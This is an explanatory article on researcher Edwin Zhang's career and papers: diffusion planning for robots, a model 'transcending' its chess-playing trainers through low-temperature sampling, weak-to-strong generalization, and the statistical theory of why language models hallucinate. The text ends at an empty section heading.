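# Edwin Zhang on how models surpass their trainers and why language models hallucinate

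## Edwin Zhang's career and early work on planning from language

Edwin Zhang, who also goes by Eddie, is a machine learning researcher who worked at Harvard University and OpenAI before co-founding Isara, a San Francisco company that builds software for coordinating AI agents. Two of Zhang's papers concern the gap between what a model learns from and what it produces. *Transcendence* (2024), written with seven co-authors, shows that a model trained only to imitate a group of chess players can play better than the best of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), on which Zhang is the fourth author, argues that the statistics of training lead models to produce plausible falsehoods, and that the usual way of grading models perpetuates the problem.

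Zhang studied computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and received a bachelor's degree in 2022 and a master's in 2023. Zhang's personal website lists a research internship at Meta in the summer of 2022 and a visiting position at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab the following winter, working on robots and game-playing agents that must plan far ahead. Zhang began a doctorate at Harvard in September 2023, where Milind Tambe, who applies AI to public health, was one of Zhang's close collaborators. Zhang started doing safety research at OpenAI in July 2024, and the October 2024 version of *Transcendence* lists OpenAI as an affiliation. While there, Zhang was a joint first author of "Collective alignment" with Tyna Eloundou and Mitchell Gordon. The team surveyed people in more than 19 countries about the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and changed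 the document in response.

The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI agents* reports that Zhang left OpenAI in June 2025 and that month started Isara with Henry Gasztowtt, an Oxford student of mathematics and computer science. The hallucination preprint of 4 September 2025 still lists OpenAI as Zhang's affiliation, as does a version of Zhang's website recent enough to include the preprint. Neither is strong evidence against the June date, since researchers usually list the institution where they did the work, and personal pages may be out of date. The *Nature* version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives Isara Laboratories as Zhang's present address.

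Press accounts disagree on when Isara was founded and whether Zhang completed the Harvard doctorate. Shopifreaks' *Isara raises $94M at $650M valuation backed by OpenAI* (2026) dates the founding to June 2024 and says Zhang completed the degree, while Republic World's *What Is Isara?* (2026) gives June 2025 and calls Zhang a doctoral candidate. The later date is almost certainly right, because Christ Church, Gasztowtt's Oxford college, also gives 2025, and June 2024 would put the founding a month before Zhang's job at OpenAI began. Zhang's own website describes a leave of absence from a programme entered in 2023, which fits Republic World's account and makes a completed degree unlikely.

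Isara aims to have hundreds or thousands of specialised agents (AI models that carry out tasks in several steps) divide up a problem, exchange messages and return a joint answer. By March 2026 it had raised $94 million at a $650 million valuation, from investors including OpenAI, Amity Ventures, Michael Ovitz and Stanley Druckenmiller. It had hired about a dozen researchers from Google, Meta and OpenAI but had no product on the market. It planned to sell forecasting software to investment firms first. Its demonstration used roughly 2,000 agents to forecast the price of gold. The Next Web gives no figure for the forecast's accuracy, so the demonstration is evidence that this many agents can run together, but not yet that they predict better than one.

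### Pretraining, post-training and imitation

Both of the main papers depend on a distinction between two stages in the making of a language model. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

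Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text people wrote more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next word. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. This measures how closely the model's predictions match the corpus, not whether a sentence is true or useful.

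Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn such a text predictor into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice of score is important because a score can in principle favour true answers over false ones, or good moves over typical ones, which training a model to imitate a corpus can't do directly.

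Pretraining is a form of imitation learning. In robotics, this method involves recording the situations a demonstrator faces and the action taken in each, then training a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) to take the same actions in those situations. The policy can fail in situations that weren't recorded. If a robot arm drifts a few centimetres from the demonstrated path, it may reach a position the data don't cover, and its next mistake can take it further off. Zhang's early research was mostly about getting more out of recorded data in this setting.

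### Language Control Diffusion

The largest of these projects began during the internship at Meta. In *Language Control Diffusion*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried to make a simulated robot arm carry out instructions such as "push the red block right" using camera images. Edwin Zhang wrote the paper with Yujie Lu, Shinda Huang, William Wang (Zhang's supervisor at Santa Barbara) and Amy Zhang (a colleague from Meta). The first version appeared in October 2022 as "Language Augmented Diffusion".

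Many earlier systems had a language model break an instruction into skills from a fixed set, such as "switch on the stove", which a separate controller then executed. These systems could not carry out instructions that required skills outside the set. Zhang and colleagues built a planner that didn't need a fixed set of skills, using a diffusion model, the kind of model behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

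A diffusion model produces data by removing noise. During training one takes a clean example τ, mixes it with random noise ε in a proportion that depends on a randomly chosen step t, and has a network predict the noise:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · τ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, t, instruction)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, and ᾱₜ sets how much of the original remains at step t. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise a little at a time until the example is clean. Image generators produce pictures this way, while Language Control Diffusion produces a plan, which is a sequence of future states for the robot to pass through. The instruction guides which plan the model generates. T5-XXL, a frozen language model with 11 billion parameters, turns the instruction into numbers that the network takes as input.

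Diffuser, an earlier diffusion planner, had worked well when a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, described the robot's state. Planning with camera images amounts to generating video. The model has to generate every pixel, including background irrelevant to the task, and it tends to get the gripper's exact position wrong, which does matter. Zhang and colleagues tried training Diffuser directly on the images but gave up after two weeks on a server with eight graphics cards because the training had not converged.

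They addressed this by splitting the work between a low-level controller and a diffusion planner. They first trained the controller, using an existing design called HULC, to reach a nearby goal state from the current one. The controller includes an encoder that compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers. They then froze the encoder, ran the whole dataset through it, and trained the planner on the compressed states, keeping only every c-th state of each recording. In use, the planner generates a series of compressed goals, the controller works towards the first for c steps, and the planner then makes a new plan from wherever the arm has ended up.

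Most of the saving in computation comes from the compression. Each state in a plan takes 32 numbers, while the two compressed versions of Diffuser built for comparison use 256 and 1,024. Encoding each image only once often cuts the memory needed for training by a factor of 100 to 200, which allows larger batches and more updates per second. Keeping only every c-th state also shortens the plan, and a faster sampling procedure reduces the number of noise-removal steps.

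Compression could throw away something the robot needs. Zhang and his coauthors argue that the encoder should keep what matters for acting, because it learned its compression while learning to choose actions. They also prove that planning in the compressed space reduces performance by at most an amount proportional to ε (here an error, not the noise), provided that the controller's action is never further than ε from the best action and that small changes in action cause only small changes in the next state. This guarantee is limited because it depends on the worst-case error over all states, whereas training minimises an average over recorded ones, and the paper acknowledges gaps between theory and practice. The bound also contains the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards. At γ = 0.99 that factor is close to 20,000, so ε would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative,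 and the case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

The main test was CALVIN, a simulated tabletop with 34 tasks, where the arm must also carry out up to five instructions in a row. SPIL, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, builds on previously learned skills.

| System | One task (%) | Five in a row (%) | Average tasks completed, out of five | Seconds per inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
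| Language Control Diffusion | 88.7 | 32.2 | 2.88 | 0.336 |
| SPIL | 84.6 | 28.6 | 2.67 | 0.005 |
| HULC | 82.6 | 26.5 | 2.57 | 0.005 |
| Diffuser, small compressed space | 47.3 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| Diffuser, large compressed space | 37.4 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 5.02 |

The lead over SPIL on single tasks is solid. On five tasks in a row, the lead is smaller than the variation between the three training runs (a standard deviation of 5.2 points), so the ranking could change with a few more runs. The ranking against Diffuser is not in doubt.

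The new planner runs 3.3 to 15 times faster than the two versions of Diffuser, but HULC and SPIL, which don't need to remove noise repeatedly, are more than 60 times faster than the new planner. Training the planner took 13.3 hours, and training the controller beneath it took another 82.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from diffusion, since any high-level planner might have helped. They replaced the diffusion model with a plain feed-forward network and then with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and gave both an easier version of the language problem. The feed-forward network completed an average of 2.60 tasks, about the same as HULC alone, and the transformer completed 2.36. On five tasks held out of training, the full system succeeded 61% of the time, compared with about 13% for Diffuser. The full system's success rate ranged from 35% for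 pushing a red block left to 90% for pushing a block into a drawer.

The authors treat the recorded demonstrations as optimal, so the planner only has to copy them faithfully. Zhang's later paper *Transcendence* drops that assumption and uses "expert" for any source of training data, however weak.

### An AI policymaker in a simulated economy

At Harvard, Zhang turned to planning economic policy. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper whose nine authors include Gasztowtt, proposed a framework called Social Environment Design for testing policies in simulation. Simulated citizens first vote on a goal, such as total output or the welfare of the worst-off. An AI policymaker then sets the rules of the economy to serve that goal, and the citizens respond in their own interest. The next round of voting starts from the resulting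 state of the economy.

The paper's example is an apple-picking game. Apples regrow only if the players leave some on the trees, so a player who takes them all ruins the patch for everyone. The policymaker sets tax rates for three income brackets and shares the revenue equally. The players' preferences determine how much weight the policymaker gives to output and how much to the poorest player. The paper was released with code for the game but no experimental results, since it was meant as a research agenda. The problems it leaves open include how to protect minority views in the vote, how to model people who do not reason perfectly, and whether the simulation can grow to thousands or millions of agents.

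The Next Web calls this paper the intellectual foundation of Isara. Both involve large numbers of interacting agents, but the paper's simulated citizens pursue their own rewards under rules set by someone else, whereas Isara's agents are supposed to work together on one task. The paper does not test whether agents can do that.

### What belongs to Zhang

Zhang is listed first, out of alphabetical order, on *Transcendence*, *Language Control Diffusion* and the policymaking paper. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work. The four names on the hallucination paper are in alphabetical order, so Zhang's last place there doesn't indicate how much Zhang contributed. Zhang writes on the website of having "helped propose" that evaluations should take expressions of uncertainty into account, which suggests a part in the grading proposal but doesn't show who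 worked out the theorems.

The *Edwin Zhang* page on dblp, a widely used computer science database, includes 2020 papers on search engines for Covid-19 research. These papers are not on Zhang's own list and appear to be by someone else with the same name.

Zhang's master's thesis, *Towards Generalist Agents through Scaling Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is the best source for views that are Zhang's alone. In it, Zhang defines intelligence as the capacity to accomplish a set objective and proposes a "Computability Hypothesis" that almost all practically significant problems are computable. Zhang argues that any such problem can become a reinforcement learning (RL) problem with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and so "solving RL is solving intelligence". Zhang concludes from the success of language models that reinforcement learning should also grow its models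 and datasets together, learning from fixed records where live trial and error would be slow or dangerous, as with self-driving cars.

The doubtful step in this argument is the one from computable to solvable by reward. Some problems have computable answers that no machine could reach in practice, and Zhang recognises this by proposing to rank problems by the time and memory that the best algorithm would need. It is less clear who would assign the 1 or the 0 for war or economic inequality, which Zhang names among the problems worth solving. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else also gives "I don't know" the same score as a confident mistake. Two years later, the hallucination paper, which Zhang co-wrote, identified this scoring rule as a reason why language models guess.

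## How a model can outperform the players it imitates

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) identifies when a model trained only on weak players' chess games will also play weakly, and when it can outperform them.

In their setting, k experts supply the training data. Expert i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x), and a reward r(x, y) measures how good the move is. The average reward of a player f over the positions in a test is

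R(f) = average over x of [ Σ_y f(y|x) · r(x, y) ]

A model achieves transcendence when

R(model) > max{R(f₁), …, R(f_k)}

so it has to beat the best expert, and beating the typical one isn't enough.

### Why exact imitation falls short

The training penalty for a language model is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If every expert is equally likely to supply the move in every position, those frequencies are the average of the experts' probabilities. Reward is linear in the probabilities, so the model's reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

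R(model) = (1/k) · [R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ max{R(f₁), …, R(f_k)}

An average can't exceed its largest member, so a perfect imitator that samples at temperature 1, picking moves with exactly the probabilities it learned, never achieves transcendence. A bigger network or more games wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any function. The proof also assumes that the experts are equally likely to supply each move. If players supplied more of the moves in positions they handle well, the average would favour good play and could outperform the best individual.

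### Low temperature as a vote

Temperature changes how a trained model picks its output, with no further training. In its usual form, a temperature τ turns the learned probabilities p into

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ_z p(z)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the move probabilities don't change. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 1. The paper's theorems use a slightly different formula with the same limit.

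Suppose a position offers three moves, of which only the middle one is correct, and a correct move earns a reward of 1.

| | Left | Middle (correct) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expert B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Each expert scores 0.4, and so does a model that samples from their average at temperature (τ) 1. The model plays the correct move 47% of the time at τ = 0.5, about 90% at τ = 0.1, and almost always as τ approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, but the model averages the experts' probabilities rather than counting their favourite moves. Each expert prefers a wrong move, so counting favourites would produce a tie between left and right. The middle move has the highest average probability because the experts err in different directions. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called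 *Transcendence*, compare the process to a novice who plays whichever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest.

The same procedure makes play worse when the experts share a mistake. If expert B's probabilities were (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), both experts would still score 0.4, but the average would be (0.55, 0.4, 0.05). A model at low temperature would then play the left move every time and score nothing.

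A model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always playing the most probable move would beat that expert. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in two idealised cases.

In the first, a single expert picks a move uniformly at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. With 20 legal moves and ρ = 0.5, the best move has probability 0.525 and every other move has 0.025, so a low temperature removes the errors. This works for any ρ below 1, so denoising can work with just one player, whose errors can cancel out over many games.

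In the second case, several experts have complementary skills. Each plays perfectly in its own set of positions and uniformly at random everywhere else, and the test includes positions from at least two of these sets. With ten experts and 20 moves, the best move has an average probability of 0.145, and every other move has 0.045. At low temperature, the model then plays perfectly everywhere, which none of the experts can do.

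Both proofs assume that mistakes are uniformly random. Chess players' mistakes usually aren't, since many beginners make the same tempting capture. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real mistakes vary enough for the vote to work.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter transformers, which they call ChessFormers, on games from the free chess site Lichess. The full collection held about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, and were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

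Each model played 100 games at each of three difficulty levels against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers calibrated the three Stockfish levels on Lichess, at ratings of roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. They then measured the models' strength with Glicko-2, a rating system that also estimates the uncertainty of each rating.

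At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. In one passage of the paper, the rating of the model capped at 1000 is given as nearer 1450, which is still far above its cap. A player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% against the weaker player. The models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap, and its rating was similar to those of the players in its data.

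To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move the model made at temperature 0.001, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning (%) | 37.80 | 39.95 |
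| Move is Stockfish's first choice (%) | 22.61 | 29.61 |
| Move is among its top three (%) | 44.00 | 54.26 |
| Move is among its top five (%) | 56.27 | 66.86 |

A gain of 2.15 percentage points can produce a jump of nearly 500 rating points because the model makes about 38 moves in a game. Temperature makes little difference in most positions, but in some it adds more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders that the rest of the crowd would have avoided.

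The experiment differs from the theory in two ways. First, the proofs treat a whole move as a single output, but ChessFormer writes moves one character at a time, and choosing the likeliest character at each step doesn't always give the likeliest move. Second, most positions from the middle of a game occur only once in the data, so there is no set of moves to take a majority vote over, and the model has to pool what players did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues show that the model's internal representations group positions partly by who is winning. This makes pooling plausible but doesn't show that it produces the gains.

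### Why the strongest dataset gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. Their idea is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, whereas a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. To check this, they measured how widely players' choices spread in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, using normalised entropy:

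H = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y) / log₂(number of legal moves)

H is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when all legal moves are equally common. H was highest in the dataset capped at 1000 and lowest in the one capped at 1500.

That ordering is consistent with the explanation, but three datasets can't establish it. Diversity fell as skill rose, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The measurement also leaves out most of the middle game, where many decisive blunders occur. All three models ended up near 1500, and a simpler explanation may be that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much further whatever its data. A better test would hold skill and model size fixed and vary only how much the players' errors overlap.

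The paper varies diversity directly in a toy problem. Five artificial experts sort random points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted copy of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beats the best of them when the distortions are large and the temperature is low. In another check, several language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset based on Wikipedia articles. Lower temperatures improved their scores. This shows that reducing randomness helps outside chess, but the experiment didn't test whether the models surpassed the people who wrote their training text.

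### Is this only an ensemble effect?

Some readers objected online that "transcendence" is an inflated name for an ordinary ensemble effect, the gain from averaging many noisy judgements. Even a linear regression fitted to predict experts' judgements can outperform those experts, because it removes their inconsistencies. The blog post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* had already applied the idea to language models, using the example of Francis Galton's 1906 ox-weighing contest, where the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The critics added that the benefit disappeared for ChessFormer 1500, so averaging is a poor guide to how a model might surpass the best humans.

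The critics are right about the mechanism, and Zhang and colleagues link their result to decades of work on ensembles. Their contribution is to show that a single model trained in the ordinary way already contains an ensemble, that sampling at temperature 1 can't exploit it, and that sampling at a low temperature sometimes can. They also write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert, or that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning.

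How much denoising can improve a model depends on how much of human error is noise rather than bias. A commenter on the earlier post asked why most human error couldn't be bias. Where most of it is, the crowd agrees on the wrong answer, and a vote only makes the model more confident in that answer.

### Three modes of transcendence

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Edwin Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to cases that voting doesn't cover. They distinguish skill denoising, the mechanism in the chess paper, from skill selection and skill generalization.

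Skill selection occurs when people write more about subjects they understand. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse, and each writes 90% of the text on their own subject. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each scores 60%. A model that copies the combined text exactly scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%, even at temperature 1. The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model sampling at temperature 1 can beat both only if

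average over x of [ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) ] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on question x and g is the share of the text on x that the expert wrote. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it more.

The researchers tested all three modes on an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining. In the denoising test, each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had its own false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, scored over 80% after training on text from 100 of these experts. A correct answer given by only a fifth of the experts can easily be the most common one when the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own 20%.

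In the skill selection test, the experts specialised in different clusters of facts, and each knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. The model's accuracy rose as the experts kept more strictly to their specialities, and it was nearly perfect when there were enough experts who mostly did so. The reason for the test was that non-experts often share misconceptions, but the simulated experts' false beliefs were again random and separate, so some of the accuracy may come from denoising.

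Skill generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know where a person died and another who governs that place, and the model has to combine these facts to name the governor. The researchers trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that an individual expert could answer. The model scored 34% on questions that required knowledge from two experts, compared with 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data. Rewriting the single facts in more varied language raised accuracy to 37%.

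Letting the model write out the intermediate answer first raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into skill selection, because each step becomes a question that some expert can answer.

The model got only 34% of the new combinations right, a modest result given its near-perfect recall of the single facts. The authors argue that a learner biased towards simple solutions should combine facts once storing them separately takes less room than memorising every two-step answer. The training set had more two-step examples than the world had facts, so evidently either the model's bias towards simplicity was too weak for this argument to hold, or combining facts is harder for the network than they assume. The taxonomy also leaves out what they call skill discovery, where a model acquires an ability that isn't a combination of its sources' abilities.

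### When the student already knows more

Weak-to-strong generalization also produces a student that beats its source, but usually for a different reason. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. They measured success as

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when training also reinforced its confidence in its own answers where they conflicted with the supervisor's. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the students usually recovered only about 10%.

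ChessFormer began with no knowledge of chess and benefited from learning from many players who made different errors. GPT-4 had one supervisor, but it had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to perform. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on 471 snapshots of two language models, taken at successive points in pretraining. Students from the earliest snapshots did not outperform a smaller supervisor, but later ones did.

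But prior knowledge isn't always necessary. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that in linear regression, a student with no advantage over its teacher can still outperform it if trained on a suitable number of teacher-labelled examples. The student learns too little from too few examples and reproduces the teacher's errors if given too many. Filtering out errors this way is closer to denoising than to drawing out hidden knowledge.

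Methods that work on small models may not carry over to larger ones. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents searching for better training methods raised the share of the gap recovered from 0.23 to 0.97 on a pair of small models. Their best method produced no statistically significant improvement on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.

### Whether predicting people can require exceeding them

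According to another argument, imitation imposes no ceiling in principle, even without a crowd. The essay *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* describes a model that has to predict which positions of Mars the astronomer Tycho Brahe will write in his journal. Brahe got the positions by looking at the sky, but to predict them the model has to work out how planets move, which Brahe never did, and training rewards progress toward that. A comment on the earlier blog post gives a more extreme example, a web page that lists hashes (short codes computed from texts) before the texts themselves. The page's author computed each hash from a known text, which is easy, but a model reading from left to right must recover the text from the hash, which can be practically impossible.

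This doesn't contradict the proof about temperature 1, because the proof assumes that the expert and the model face the same input. Brahe had the sky and the page's author had the original text, but the model had neither. The argument shows that better prediction can require greater than human ability, but not that training will produce it. The essay itself notes that language models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Some text can't be predicted at any level of intelligence, such as the first paper to describe a newly discovered bacterium.

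Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so AI models can now produce results that no human source contained. The proof doesn't show that imitation was the cause, because developers also train such models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer that no person has written.

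## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Language models repeat errors from their training data, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce false statements even if the data contained none. A model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting passages from an error-free corpus, but it would then do badly at matching the probabilities of the text, which is the goal of pretraining. The proof therefore connects a model's errors to how closely it fits its data, through the simpler task of telling valid text from errors.

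### Is-It-Valid classification

The theory starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. Training text comes from a distribution p that never produces an error. The model learns an approximation p̂ of p, and its error rate is the probability that it generates a text in E.

Is-It-Valid classification is a yes-or-no test on these texts. Half the items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the classifier, since it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. Theorem 1 then gives

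error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of real text that does:

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

Theorem 2 extends this to prompted answers. The ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, and the threshold becomes 1 divided by that smallest number.

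Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of people who don't appear in its data, and it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true birthdays. This gives it a misclassification rate of one half, because it is right about all the errors. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

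### The proof, above and below the threshold

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Errors make up half the test in equal shares, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The model generates each accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, so its error rate in this region is at least twice the misclassification rate there.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If B is everything below the threshold, these mistakes have a total weight of p(B)/2, and doubling that gives p(B). The model's output falls in B with probability p̂(B), which differs from p(B) by δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each one in B has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors. Adding the two regions gives the theorem. The argument doesn't depend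 on transformers or on predicting one word at a time.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose 70% of real text lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's output does. Multiplying every probability above the threshold by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the training penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the penalty changes with this multiplier. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and δ isn't zero, training has not yet reached a minimum.

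OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, the model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse afterwards. This evidence is indirect because δ concerns generated text, not a choice among four options.

### Facts that appear once

The misclassification rate is high when no pattern separates true statements from false ones. Theorem 3 covers an extreme case, in which each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. A model can memorise the answers in its data, but the data contain no information about the rest, so the error rate depends on how often unseen questions come up.

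Alan Turing devised a way to estimate, from the data alone, the chance that the next example will be new. The estimate is the share of examples that are singletons, meaning that their question is answered nowhere else in the data. The reasoning is to remove one example at random and treat it as the next one, which is new exactly when it is a singleton.

Kalai and colleagues complete the proof with a trick about timing. Training can't depend on answers that are missing from the data, so one can imagine drawing those answers at random after training has finished. By then the classifier has already accepted or rejected every candidate, and on average it does no better than a coin toss. Twice one half is one, so the error rate is at least the chance of meeting an unseen question, less some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

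error rate ≥ sr − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound depends heavily on N:

| Training examples | Correction for number of wrong answers | Correction for sample size | Minimum error rate before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
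| 1 million | 0.5 points | 11.8 points | about 8% |
| 100 million | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | about 18% |

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorises the answers it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting.

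"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarizes the result this way: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is slightly loose, since the singleton rate is a share of examples, not of facts. If a corpus gives the birthdays of twenty obscure people once each and Einstein's eighty times, 20 of its 21 facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate also weights each question by how often it comes up, so the question about Einstein has the most weight there too.

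Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model learns how often people decline to answer a question, which reflects gaps in the writers' knowledge, not in the data.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked hallucination to facts that appear once in the training data, though their analysis did not include prompts or abstentions. Predicting text well is a different goal from generating true statements. Their example is a sentence about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but almost any sentence of this kind that a model makes up will be false.

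Kalai and Vempala's theorem compares the model with real text at many levels of probability, while the later theorem uses a single threshold. The earlier theorem is also much weaker for birthdays. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods from the singleton rate. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the theorem gives no useful bound when the singleton rate is 20%. The later theorem subtracts only half a point, but it assumes that facts are fully independent, while Kalai and Vempala allow some dependence.

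### Errors with other causes

Many false statements concern things a model could have learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues classify V3's miscount as the error of a poor model.

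An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should be completed with "her mind" and "his mind", respectively. Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for each. Theorem 4, which covers multiple-choice questions without abstention, implies that any trigram model errs at least half the time on this pair.

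Poor models may also explain invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. Authors and publishers list titles in many places, so few should be singletons, and the bound in Theorem 3 would be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model might lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else, and that looking titles up in a database would help. This is plausible, but it means the singleton theorem doesn't account for the fabricated court cases that made hallucination famous.

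Computationally hard problems also cause errors. If a model can't break a secure code, it can't distinguish the correct decryption of a message from a random one, so by Theorem 2, a calibrated model must output wrong decryptions. More training data wouldn't help. Unfamiliar prompts can also cause errors. For example, a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training data, and the model may answer it incorrectly. Models also copy false claims from their training text, although post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

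### Testing the singleton prediction

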